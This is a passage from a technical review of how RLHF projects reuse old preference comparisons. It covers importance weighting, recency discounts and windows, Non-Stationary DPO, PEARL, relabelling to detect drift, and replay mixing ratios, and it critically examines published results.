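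2. A reward model trains on these pairs, each with its importance weight for the current policy. In the first stage the current policy is the SFT policy, so every weight is 1.
3. PPO trains the policy against this reward model for a fixed number of sampled responses (100,000 in the language experiments). The KL penalty measures distance from the policy that began the stage.
4. The developer resets the value network and the optimiser's running averages, which belong to the old reward model, and returns to step 2 with the same pairs and new weights.

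Strictly, the weights go out of date after every policy update, but retraining the reward model that often would take too much compute. The KL penalty changes because it is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. A reweighted reward model should be most accurate near the current policy, so the penalty no longer has to keep the policy near the SFT policy.

From the second stage on, the method therefore differs from ordinary PPO in having a new reward model, a new reference policy for the penalty, and a fresh value network. Any of these could improve the result.

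### Full weights on a two-dimensional problem

The importance weights themselves succeeded most clearly in the demonstration where responses are points on a plane and the reward model has only four hidden units. Ackermann and colleagues used the weights without flattening them and retrained the reward model after every 200,000 samples. Each retraining made the reward model accurate again around the current policy. After three stages, the policy was close to the best possible one, while ordinary PPO stopped improving.

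The problem suits importance weighting well. The first policy is a normal distribution with a variance of 0.7 in each direction, on a square with sides of length 3, so its samples cover most of the region where a later policy could lie. Suppose a later policy has the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.2. Its KL divergence from the first policy is only 1.9 nats, no pair has a weight above about 306, and 100,000 old comparisons have an effective sample size of about 1,200, which is plenty for a network with fewer than 20 parameters. The network is also badly misspecified, which is when weighting should help.

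### Results on summaries and chatbot answers

In the language tasks, the policies summarised Reddit posts or answered short chatbot requests. Each SFT policy generated 278,496 pairs, and a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled them. The table gives win rates, the percentage of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's response to the dataset's reference response. Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models.

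| Task and policy | SFT policy | DPO | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
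| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three runs with different random seeds, and each of the others comes from a single run. For the 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the researchers replaced PPO with GRPO, a related algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of training a value network.

The method beat PPO in every row, with large gains on summaries. The two-stage version did so with 200,000 training samples, while PPO used 300,000. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is less impressive because PPO did unusually badly there, finishing well below DPO.

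The chatbot gains are much smaller, at 3.2 points for Pythia and 3.4 for Qwen with three stages, and Qwen's lead over DPO is only 1.9 points. PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across the three Pythia runs on summaries, so a difference of about 3 points between single runs could be due to chance.

Ackermann and colleagues repeated the Pythia 1B summarisation experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as the judge to check that the gains did not depend on one gold model. The win rate was 57.0% for PPO, 62.9% for two stages and 70.4% for three. GPT-4.1 nano slightly favoured whichever response came first, so in the final evaluation the team showed it each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as ties. The same model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so people might not see the same improvement.

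Further stages brought diminishing returns. In a single run on summaries, the win rate rose from 71.7% with three stages to 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five. Training Pythia 1B with three stages took 653 minutes, 19% longer than the 549 minutes with PPO. The Qwen chatbot's answers also became slightly less varied. Twenty answers to the same prompt fell into an average of 11.3 groups by meaning, compared with 11.9 under PPO.

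### How much the weights contributed

Ackermann and colleagues separated the effects of some of the changes with an ablation, which adds or removes parts of a method to see what each one does. They ran it on summaries with Pythia 1B and one random seed.

| Version | Reward model | KL reference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Original | SFT policy | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | Original | SFT policy | 60.0% |
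| PPO with a moving reference | Original | Previous stage's policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | Retrained with weights | Previous stage's policy | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | Retrained with weights | Previous stage's policy | 71.7% |

Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate by 7.9 points, which is 88% of the two-stage method's gain over PPO and 65% of the three-stage method's. The same step is used in ProRL, a method for long reinforcement learning runs from about the same time, where it is called a reference reset.

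The remaining gap, at most 4.2 points, includes the effects of everything that changed with the retrained reward model. Isolating the effect of the weights would require retraining the reward model at each stage on the same pairs with equal weights. Neither the July 2025 preprint nor the conference version reports such a run.

It would probably have done about as well, because flattening with η = 0.001 left the weights almost equal. Even at a divergence of K = 50 nats from the SFT policy, the logarithm of a pair's weight has a standard deviation of only 0.014, so the weights typically differ by a little over 1%. The effective sample size is more than 99.9% of the number of comparisons.

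In the example with three response lengths, full importance weights change the slope of the linear reward from +0.31 to −0.31. Weights flattened with η = 0.001 change it by 0.0006, about a thousandth of the necessary correction.

If the weights mattered, stronger ones should have changed the results systematically. The researchers tried several values of η with two stages, again with one run each. In the table, α is the old policy's share in the denominator of the relative weights, and α = 1 gives ordinary ratios.

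| η | α | Standard deviation of the log weight at K = 50 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.014 | 74.4% |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.014 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.0 | 0.042 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 72.2% |
| PPO | – | – | 64.4% |

The win rate shows no consistent trend, falling, recovering and falling again as the log weights grow 30-fold. Excess variance can't explain the lack of improvement, because even at η = 0.03 the effective sample size is about 84% of the total. The dip at η = 0.003 probably reflects random variation between runs, which is around 4 points, as large as the whole gap that the weights might explain.

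The setting closest to a per-token average is η = 0.01. Ackermann and colleagues say it is η = 0.001, but the two settings performed equally well, so the error makes no practical difference here.

Why might retraining help if the weights are nearly equal? One possibility is that it averages out the reward models' errors. With a penalty of β per nat, the best policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). If each stage reaches its best policy and then becomes the reference for the next, the policy after three stages is proportional to

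π_SFT · exp( (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) / β )

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the three reward models. This is the policy that would result from training once on their average, with a third of the penalty. Two networks trained on the same pairs usually make somewhat different mistakes if their training differs in random ways, such as the order of the data. A response that scores highly only because of an error in r₁ would then lose some of its advantage in later stages. Averaging reward models helped fresh agents in McKinney and colleagues' gridworld for a similar reason.

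The formula also suggests that moving the reference with an unchanged reward model amounts to weakening the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tried weaker penalties in ordinary PPO, with β from 0.05 down to 0.001. This improved PPO, but no value matched the three-stage method in best gold score or in score at a given divergence. Their main results use β = 0.05 for PPO on the smaller Pythia models, although 0.03 later turned out to be better, so those results somewhat overstate the three-stage method's advantage. They did not tune β for that method either.

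The comparison with weaker penalties suggests that the full procedure does more than loosen the KL constraint. The procedure's advantage over PPO persisted when the researchers cut the dataset to as few as 25,000 pairs, though DPO did better than both when data was scarce. A developer who cannot afford new labels therefore has a reason to try it. The language results support retraining in stages with a moving reference, but they provide almost no evidence on whether importance weights help.

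For the language experiments, the researchers report how good the policies were but not how accurately each reward model ranked the current policy's outputs, which is what weighting should improve. They also did not have the gold model label new pairs from the current policy, which would show how much of the benefit of fresh comparisons the method recovers. All the old pairs came from the SFT policy, so the experiments do not show how the method would work with comparisons collected over several rounds.

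### Weighting by the current policy alone

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies much stronger weights, but to DPO rather than to a reward model. It weights each stored preference pair by a version of π(chosen) · π(rejected), the product of the two responses' probabilities under the current policy. The reasoning is that if one sampled pairs of responses from the current policy endlessly and kept only those already in the preference dataset, where labels are available, each stored pair would appear in proportion to this product.

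This weight leaves out the source model's probability, so it is not a true importance weight. The thought experiment obscures this by treating the dataset as a fixed list of pairs. An exact ratio was impossible in the main experiments because the pairs came from UltraFeedback, which includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public.

Raw products of token probabilities would also be extremely small and uneven, so Zhou and colleagues average over the tokens of each response and correct for the policy's confidence:

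w(y) = exp( (1/T) · Σₜ ln [ π(yₜ) / Σᵥ π(v)² ] )

T is the response's length in tokens, yₜ is its token at position t, and v runs over all the tokens that could appear there. The sum of squares is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. If ten tokens are equally likely at some position, each has a probability of 0.1 and the sum of squares is also 0.1, so each has a ratio of 1. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the sum is 0.82 and the ratios are 1.10 and 0.12. A response that is typical of the policy therefore gets a weight near 1, whether the policy concentrates probability on one token at each position or spreads it over many. A pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights, and training recalculates it at every step.

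On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, WPO outperformed DPO with both models on which Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods. The length-adjusted win rate, averaged over five runs, rose from 20.6% to 24.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. These differences are several times the standard deviation between runs. Without the correction for confidence, the Mistral model reached only 22.0%.

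Fresh responses helped far more than weighting did. When the researchers built pairs from the SFT policy's own outputs plus one answer from GPT-4 Turbo, ordinary DPO reached 37.9% with Mistral and 44.2% with Llama 3. WPO added 4.1 and 1.6 points, respectively. These pairs also gained strong answers and new labels from GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of freshness. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that weighting does not close the gap with training on the policy's own outputs.

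WPO's gains may not come from correcting the distribution of pairs. A correction for response shift should need to weight each pair by both responses, but weighting by the rejected response alone did about as well as the full method, while weighting by the chosen response alone did worse than DPO in most settings. Another explanation is that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, which may do little good and some harm when the policy would almost never write them, and WPO gives such pairs less weight. This explanation doesn't apply to reward models, which assign scores rather than probabilities, so WPO's gains may not carry over to reward-model training.

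The gains were also less reliable in other evaluations. WPO's average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning was 0.2 to 1.4 points below DPO's in all four comparisons. In the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, WPO beat DPO in three of the six combinations of model and task and lost in the other three, although they describe the improvement as consistent. They implemented WPO without the correction for confidence, and their pairs came from the SFT policy itself, so the weights had less mismatch to address at the start of training.

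### Weights in networks that can fit all their data

Even large importance weights can lose their effect if a network has enough parameters to fit every training example and trains for long enough. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, networks with heavier weights on dogs classified more images as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the networks' answers. Majority votes from networks with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks with the same weighting but different random seeds agreed on 78%.

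The shape of the loss explains the effect. When a network fits an example by a wide margin m, the logistic loss is close to exp(−m), and a weight w only shifts the margin:

w · exp(−m) = exp( −(m − ln w) )

An example with a weight of 256 therefore has the same influence as an unweighted one whose margin is smaller by ln 256, or about 5.5. This difference is large when typical margins are 2 or 3. But a network that fits every example can keep reducing the loss by enlarging all the margins, and 5.5 hardly matters once they reach several hundred. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same form, with the reward gap as the margin, so the argument applies to reward models too.

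Byrd and Lipton considered whether weights might be unnecessary because a network able to fit everything is correctly specified. They flipped 5% of the training labels at random, so that no rule could be right about every image. The weights still had little effect, because the network could memorise the wrong labels. A large reward model could likewise fit contradictory judgements of similar pairs without having learned the true preferences, and weights would then have little effect on how it scores new outputs.

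BERT, an early language model, needed more than 100 passes through a dataset of sentence pairs before the effect of the most extreme weights settled down, but developers usually fine-tune it for only three or four. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove that the effect of the weights slowly disappears for linear models trained indefinitely on perfectly separable data. Their bound on the remaining effect shrinks as 1/log(t), where t is the number of training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. The weights continue to determine the solution when the model cannot separate the data. A smaller study, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same fading on separable synthetic data. It also found a difference between misspecified and correctly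 specified models on data that a model could not separate.

A reward model that trains for only a few passes should therefore still respond to importance weights. The two-dimensional demonstration is an extreme case, since a network with four hidden units cannot fit a reward with many peaks however long it trains. The language experiments are closer to the opposite extreme. Their labels always favored the response that the gold model scored higher, so a large enough reward model could in principle fit every pair. Stronger weights might have made a difference there only if training stopped early.

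Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the importance weights' influence by preventing the margins from growing without limit, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. However, the strength of the correction then depends on the strength of the penalty, and there is no obvious rule for deciding how strong to make the penalty.

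Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the loss rather than the number of parameters. They propose a loss that falls as a power of the margin, such as 1/m, instead of exponentially. With the 1/m loss, an example with weight w and margin m has influence w/m², so an example with 256 times the weight of another has the same influence when its margin is 16 times as large, however large the margins grow. On image datasets with imbalanced classes or misleading correlations, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the usual loss with weights. In their theoretical example, the best results came from raising the importance weights to the third power, the opposite of flattening them. In a reward model trained with a different loss, however, the gap between two rewards would no longer estimate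 the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other.

Removing examples had a lasting effect on the trained networks, but weighting them did not. When Byrd and Lipton left out part of one class, the networks favoured the other class, and weighting the examples to restore the balance did not correct this. Even a network that can fit all its training examples is affected by which examples it is trained on. For a large reward model trained over many passes, sampling fewer old comparisons could therefore have more effect than keeping them all at a low weight, provided that some are never used in training.

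## Discounting comparisons by age

The simplest way to leave old comparisons out of training is to set a maximum age. This hard window keeps the newest comparisons at full weight and drops the rest. It requires only the date of each label, whereas importance weighting requires the probability of every response under past and present policies. A recency discount keeps every comparison but multiplies its weight by a factor γ < 1 for each round of age.

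### A buffer of 3,000 labels

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought preference learning to modern deep reinforcement learning, used a hard window. People compared short clips of an agent playing one of seven Atari games. A reward model trained on their choices while the agent trained on the reward model's scores. Each run with human feedback used 5,500 labels, but according to the appendix, the reward model trained on a buffer of only the latest 3,000. This gave new labels enough weight once the total became large, because they "can represent a shift in distribution". The labellers had one set of instructions per game, so the shift was mainly in the agent's play, and the window addressed response shift rather than label drift.

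The buffer covered more of training than its size suggests because the labelling rate fell over the run. The team collected 500 comparisons from an untrained agent, then reduced the rate roughly in proportion to 5/(T + 5), where T is the number of frames so far in millions. If a run of 50 million steps also counts as 50 million frames, the buffer first overflowed at about 12 million steps and had dropped all of the untrained agent's clips by about 16 million. At the end of the run, it still held labels from step 8 million onwards, which is the last 84% of training.

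Christiano and colleagues tested six changes to their method, but they didn't test keeping every label. In one test, they trained the reward model only on labels from the start of training, with poor results. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, which led to extremely long rallies. This result supports collecting new labels, but it doesn't show that dropping old ones helps. In later Atari work, Ibarz and colleagues trained on every label.

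### How much data a discount keeps

With rounds of equal size, the weights under a recency discount are 1, γ, γ² and so on, from the newest round backwards. Over many rounds they add up to 1/(1 − γ), and their squares add up to 1/(1 − γ²). Dividing the square of the first sum by the second gives the effective sample size, measured in rounds:

Effective rounds = (1 + γ) / (1 − γ)

| γ | Effective rounds in a long project | Effective rounds in a project with six |
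|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 5.8 |

A discount of 0.9 per round therefore changes little in a project as short as the six rounds of Llama 3.

In a long project, a window and a discount with the same number of effective rounds also have the same average age. A window of three rounds contains comparisons aged 0, 1 and 2, which average 1. A discount with γ = 0.5 gives a weighted average age of γ/(1 − γ), which is also 1. If the error from drift grows steadily with age, the two methods should perform about equally well.

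The three-round window gives no weight to comparisons three or more rounds old, while the discount gives them an eighth of the total. That remaining weight can preserve coverage. In the length example with a squared term, only the old pairs determine the reward for short answers. After five rounds, each of those pairs would have a weight of 1/32, but with enough training the reward model would still learn as much about short answers from them as it would at full weight.

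Keeping old comparisons at a reduced weight is a drawback when their labels are wrong. Byrd and Lipton's experiments suggest that a large network trained for many passes may end up fitting the discounted labels along with the rest. A window avoids this by removing the old comparisons from training completely.

### The best window

A longer window reduces the error due to chance but increases the error due to drift. Suppose a reward model trained on one round has a chance error of a, which falls with the square root of the number of rounds w, and that each round in the window adds a drift error of d:

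Error = a/√w + d·w

The error is lowest where its derivative, −a/(2w^(3/2)) + d, equals zero:

w = (a / 2d)^(2/3)

With a = 0.1, the best window is about 3 rounds if d = 0.01 and about 14 if d = 0.001.

| Window | Error with fast drift (d = 0.01) | Error with slow drift (d = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.110 | 0.101 |
| 3 rounds | 0.088 | 0.061 |
| 6 rounds | 0.101 | 0.047 |
| 14 rounds | 0.167 | 0.041 |
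| 30 rounds | 0.318 | 0.048 |

The choice of window does not have to be precise. With slow drift, any window from 6 to 30 rounds gives an error within 20% of the minimum. A project with six rounds and slow drift should keep all its comparisons. The discounts that match the best windows are about 0.49 for fast drift and 0.86 for slow drift.

The best window also depends on how many comparisons each round contains. Four times as many per round would halve a, and with fast drift the best window would shrink from 2.9 rounds to 1.8. The shorter window would still contain about two and a half times as many comparisons as before.

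Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, prove a bound with the same two terms. They measure drift by the discrepancy between two distributions, which is the largest difference in expected loss between them for any model that training could choose. If the discrepancy between the distributions of consecutive examples is at most Δ, and v is the VC dimension (a measure of how flexible the models are), the best window contains a number of examples proportional to (v/Δ²)^(1/3). The excess loss is then roughly proportional to (vΔ)^(1/3), so cutting the drift to a tenth only about halves the excess loss, as in the table. Earlier theorists had proved that no method can improve on this rate in general for binary classification.

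Discrepancy is unaffected by changes that make no difference to any of the models. Mohri and Muñoz Medina give an example with two distributions that barely overlap but differ only in a feature that none of the models uses. The discrepancy between the distributions is zero, so the old data are as useful as new data.

These formulas require the speed of drift, which developers rarely know. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, choose the window without it:

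1. Start with the newest example as the window.
2. Compare the window with one twice as long, by finding the function whose average differs most between them. In a learning problem, these functions are the losses of the possible models.
3. If chance could explain the difference, double the window and repeat step 2. Otherwise, stop and keep the current window.

They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, apart from a very small logarithmic term. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) improves the method for estimating the probabilities of categories, including when the number of categories is unlimited.

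Step 2 is feasible for the binary classification and linear regression problems that Mazzetto and Upfal work through, but it would be hard for a large neural network. A developer could approximate it by training separate reward models on the latest one, two, four and eight rounds and testing each on held-out comparisons from the newest round.

### Discounting under simulated label drift

Son and colleagues developed a discount for DPO that they call Non-Stationary DPO. They begin with a dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a reward that can change over time:

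P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ( r(A, t) − r(B, t) )

Training estimates only the reward at the present time, T, from labels of every age:

Loss = − Σᵢ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) · log σ( r(chosenᵢ, T) − r(rejectedᵢ, T) )

The label came from the reward at time tᵢ, and the method accounts for any change since then only by discounting the comparison. It doesn't predict how preferences will change, so if they move steadily in one direction, the estimate lags behind by roughly the weighted average age of the data, which is 19 time steps for γ = 0.95.

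For DPO, the reward in this loss becomes the usual log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy. Son and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy's current reward falls short of the best policy's. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

p · √B · n^(−1/4), with γ = 1 − √( B / (p·T) )

Here p is the number of parameters in a simple log-linear policy, B is the total distance the true parameters move over the period, and n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the developer knows a limit on B, that every time step supplies a similar number of comparisons, and that the stored responses cover all the relevant features.

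If B stays fixed, halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard methods need four times as many when there is no drift. If preferences keep drifting at a constant speed, B grows in proportion to n and the bound gets worse as data accumulate. The theorem is therefore most useful when drift slows or stops.

The researchers first tested the method on a small artificial problem with eight parameters and 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The true preferences stayed the same for the first third of the steps, changed gradually during the second, and stayed at their new values for the last. Discounted training clearly outperformed ordinary DPO, reaching over 80% accuracy for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97. Hard windows eventually did about as well if they covered no more than the final 33 steps, but longer windows included conflicting labels and did worse.

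The true parameters move a distance of about 3.14, so the theoretical formula gives a discount of γ = 0.94. This is sensible because it corresponds to 31 effective time steps, close to the 33 over which preferences had been stable.

The language-model experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and three datasets with simulated drift:

| Material | Older labels | Newer labels |
|---|---|---|
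| Survey questions on global issues | Opinions from the United States | Opinions from Germany, Japan or Brazil, phased in gradually |
| UltraFeedback responses | One public reward model | A different public reward model, after a sudden switch |
| Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons | A score for helpfulness | A score for safety, after a sudden or gradual switch |

On the survey questions, discounted training predicted more than 60% of current preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. When preferences switched gradually from helpfulness to safety, its advantage was over 10 percentage points. With sudden switches, its advantage reached about 20 points when the change was recent and reversed most of the labels, but the two methods performed about equally well when the change was weaker.

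The discount has such a large advantage when the change is recent because it gives the current labels more weight. If the switch comes at step 81 of 100, only 20% of the labels are current, but with γ = 0.95 they receive about 65% of the total weight. Ordinary DPO weights all labels equally, so where old and new labels conflict, it fits the outdated majority.

Son and colleagues also tried adding the time step to each prompt to tell the model the date, but this made no meaningful difference on the survey questions, possibly because the test questions came from a later time step than any in training. Adding a guideline version that already appears in the training data could be more useful.

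The helpfulness and safety experiments gave the discount an unrealistic advantage. The researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch, so that labels from just before it had a weight of about 1% or less. A developer who knows when the guidelines changed could drop or relabel the affected earlier comparisons instead.

With no drift, discounted training matched ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. Son and colleagues conclude that the discount does no harm when drift is absent or too small to matter. But a discount of 0.95 over 100 steps reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 comparisons to 3,850, which should lower accuracy unless the model already has more data than it needs. The test set had 500 pairs, so the standard error of an accuracy score was about 2 percentage points, and a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

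The conclusion may not apply to data from several rounds of training. The researchers assigned UltraFeedback comparisons to time steps at random, so old and new responses were equally varied, and discounting the old ones could not reduce coverage. In a real project, the oldest comparisons may be the only ones that cover the outputs of early policies.

### When only some preferences change

A uniform discount reduces the weight of every old label, even if drift has affected only a few. For example, if revised guidelines change the right answers for a tenth of prompts in a six-round project, applying γ = 0.5 to all the labels leaves 2.9 effective rounds for every prompt, while applying it only to the affected tenth keeps all six rounds for the rest.

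*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) studies selective forgetting in a system that chooses responses for individual users. For each request, a small neural network predicts how the user would rate each of four responses from different language models. The system shows the user one response and learns from the rating. Since it learns nothing about the responses it does not show, it must sometimes choose one whose rating is uncertain.

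To measure uncertainty, the system records the features of its past choices in a matrix A. For a response with features g, the uncertainty is √(gᵀA⁻¹g), which is small if the system has often chosen responses with similar features. Ordinarily it only shrinks. PEARL increases it again when a prediction error is larger than that user's recent average:

A⁻¹ ← A⁻¹ + η · (error)² · g·gᵀ

The constant η controls how much uncertainty increases. Uncertainty rises in the direction of the features that led to the error, so the system explores similar responses again, while uncertainty about other responses stays low. A cap keeps uncertainty from exceeding its initial level, before any data.

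The main experiment used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. After initial training, the researchers inverted all the ratings of some users, so that their favourite responses became their least favourite. The table shows average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data with the ratings of half the users inverted.

| Method | Average rating |
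|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Complete reset of confidence when errors are high | 0.621 |
| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Discount of 0.999 per interaction | 0.614 |
| Always choosing the highest predicted rating | 0.601 |
| Discount of 0.99 per interaction | 0.581 |
| Window of 1,000 interactions | 0.560 |
| Window of 200 interactions | 0.544 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

Selective forgetting added 2.5 points when half of the users had changed and 2.7 when three-quarters had. It added only 0.2 points when a quarter of the users had their ratings inverted, although it should be most valuable when few users change. It also added 0.2 points when the ratings of three-quarters of the users changed gradually. When no users changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and always choosing the highest prediction scored 0.684, a difference that could be due to chance.

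The windows and discounts did badly partly because they dropped or down-weighted old interactions so quickly. A window of 1,000 interactions contains fewer than one per user on average, and a discount of 0.99 gives an effective sample size of only 199 interactions. The milder discount of 0.999 gives about 2,000 and did almost as well as no discount. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy did not test windows longer than 1,000 interactions.

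The experiment also differs from the paper's motivating example, in which a user starts to prefer longer answers but still cares about accuracy. Inverting every rating reverses both preferences.

PEARL's forgetting applies to its confidence rather than its data. Its network trains on at most the latest 2,000 ratings, an ordinary hard window. Applying PEARL's forgetting to stored comparisons would mean finding the topics or groups of annotators on which the reward model is unexpectedly wrong, and discounting only the old labels from those topics or groups.

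### Why age is a poor guide to response shift

Age is a reasonable guide to label drift. New guidelines, new annotators and changes in taste can make earlier labels outdated, and the older a label is, the more of these changes have happened since it was collected. There are exceptions, such as when a developer withdraws a guideline and the labels from before it become valid again, but without further information an older label is more likely to be out of date.

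The relation between age and response shift is much weaker. A policy can change more in one round than in the previous three, or return to an earlier state. Suppose the round-two comparisons come from a policy that answers everything with long lists because it was trained with a faulty reward model. The developer then goes back to the SFT policy and collects round three from a policy close to it. With γ = 0.5, the weights are 1/4 for round one, 1/2 for round two and 1 for round three. The long lists count twice as much as the round-one responses, even though the round-one responses are much closer to current outputs. A two-round window would be worse, since it would keep the lists and drop round one.

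Restarting from the SFT policy each round has a similar effect. Even without a restart, the change may be uneven. In Meta's dated batches, accuracy fell at the first unseen batch and then stayed roughly level, which does not fit a steady exponential decline.

The case for discounting also depends on the kind of staleness. Label drift biases any reward model that ignores the date, but response shift does not bias a correctly specified one. If there is only response shift and the model is correctly specified, d is zero in the window formula and the best window includes every comparison. Discounting would then only reduce the effective sample size, and possibly coverage.

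Developers can measure response shift directly instead of relying on age. Mohri and Muñoz Medina propose an algorithm that does this. It combines models from different time steps, giving each a weight w_t, with the weights adding up to 1. It chooses the weights that minimise

λ · Σₜ w_t² + Σₜ w_t · (discrepancyₜ + lossₜ)

The constant λ controls how evenly the algorithm spreads the weights, and the second sum moves weight away from models that performed badly or came from conditions unlike the present. A model from an old but similar period can therefore keep a high weight. In a simulated regression problem, this weighting did better than equal weights or a window of the last 100 models, but the researchers gave the algorithm the true discrepancies.

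A developer could estimate response shift from unlabelled responses if the reward model can represent the annotators' preferences. Estimating label drift requires new labels because the responses themselves have not changed, and age is most useful as a substitute when those labels are missing.

### Relabelling a sample of old pairs

Having current annotators judge a random sample of old pairs again can reveal label drift, but only alongside a measure of ordinary inconsistency.

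*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports how often people changed their answers in a much larger study than the ten-person test of chatbot preferences. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six scenarios appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to the same scenario 6% to 20% of the time, with more changes when the choice involved more trade-offs.

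If these figures mean that people give their usual answer 80% to 94% of the time, two separate judgements of the same pair would disagree in 11% to 32% of cases. The top of this range matches the 32% disagreement in the chatbot study.

Early pairs are often easier to judge than recent ones, so a developer who used the reversal rate on recent pairs as the baseline could miss real drift. It is safer to have current annotators judge the same old pairs twice, a few days apart. Let A_new be the agreement between the two new judgements and A_old the agreement between a new judgement and the original label. If annotators were as consistent then as now, the share of pairs on which the underlying preference has reversed is

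Share reversed = (A_new − A_old) / (2·A_new − 1)

For example, if the new judgements agree with each other on 80% of pairs but with the original labels on 70%, about 17% of preferences have reversed. This assumes that the original annotators were as consistent as the new ones. If they were less careful, their errors would look the same as drift.

The pattern of reversals then suggests a treatment:

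| Result of relabelling | Treatment of old labels |
|---|---|
| No more reversals than inconsistency explains | Keep full weight; investigate response shift instead |
| Reversals increase steadily with age | Discount by age |
| Reversals jump at a particular date | Drop or relabel comparisons from before that date |
| Reversals concentrate in one topic | Discount or relabel that topic only |

If the labels have not drifted, discounting by age would correct any other cause of lost accuracy only by accident.

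No published study appears to have relabelled comparisons from earlier rounds of an RLHF project in this way. Nie and colleagues did not report having old pairs rejudged. The kidney study is close in design, but its comparisons involve patients rather than model outputs, and two weeks is short compared with the year or more that some projects last. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotator drift. If the calibration tasks included the same old pairs in every round, developers could track how judgements changed.

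Relabelling can show that judgements have changed, but newer judgements are not necessarily better. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants considered fewer factors over time, while others seemed to change their answers at random. They argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of mind but ignore changes caused by tiredness or inattention. A recency discount favours the newest label in both cases. Before using one, a developer could ask experts to judge a sample of the pairs whose labels were reversed, and keep the old labels at full weight if the experts agree with them.

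## Mixing ratios and the choice of old comparisons to replay

In published projects, developers usually control the influence of old comparisons by choosing how many to include in the training set rather than by weighting the loss. They might keep every old comparison, take the same number from each round, or fill half of each training batch with new comparisons and half with old ones. Training again on stored examples is called replay. A developer who replays only some of the old comparisons also needs a rule for choosing them.

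### A sampling probability is a weight

Suppose each training step draws one comparison at random, with probability qᵢ for comparison i. Let gᵢ be the gradient of that comparison's loss, which determines how the step changes the reward model's parameters. The average gradient over many draws is

Σᵢ qᵢ · gᵢ

This is also the gradient of the weighted loss with wᵢ = qᵢ. Drawing a comparison a fifth as often therefore has the same effect, on average, as giving it a fifth of the weight.

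A mixing ratio sets these probabilities by round. If a share s of each batch comes from the latest round and the rest comes evenly from k − 1 older rounds of the same size, the weight of an old comparison relative to a new one is

(1 − s) / ( (k − 1) · s )

If half of each batch is new, the weight of each old comparison relative to a new one is 1 in round two, 0.2 in round six and 0.07 in round 15. A fixed ratio therefore discounts old comparisons more heavily as a project continues, even if the policy has stopped changing. To keep the weight constant, a developer has to lower the share of new comparisons each round.

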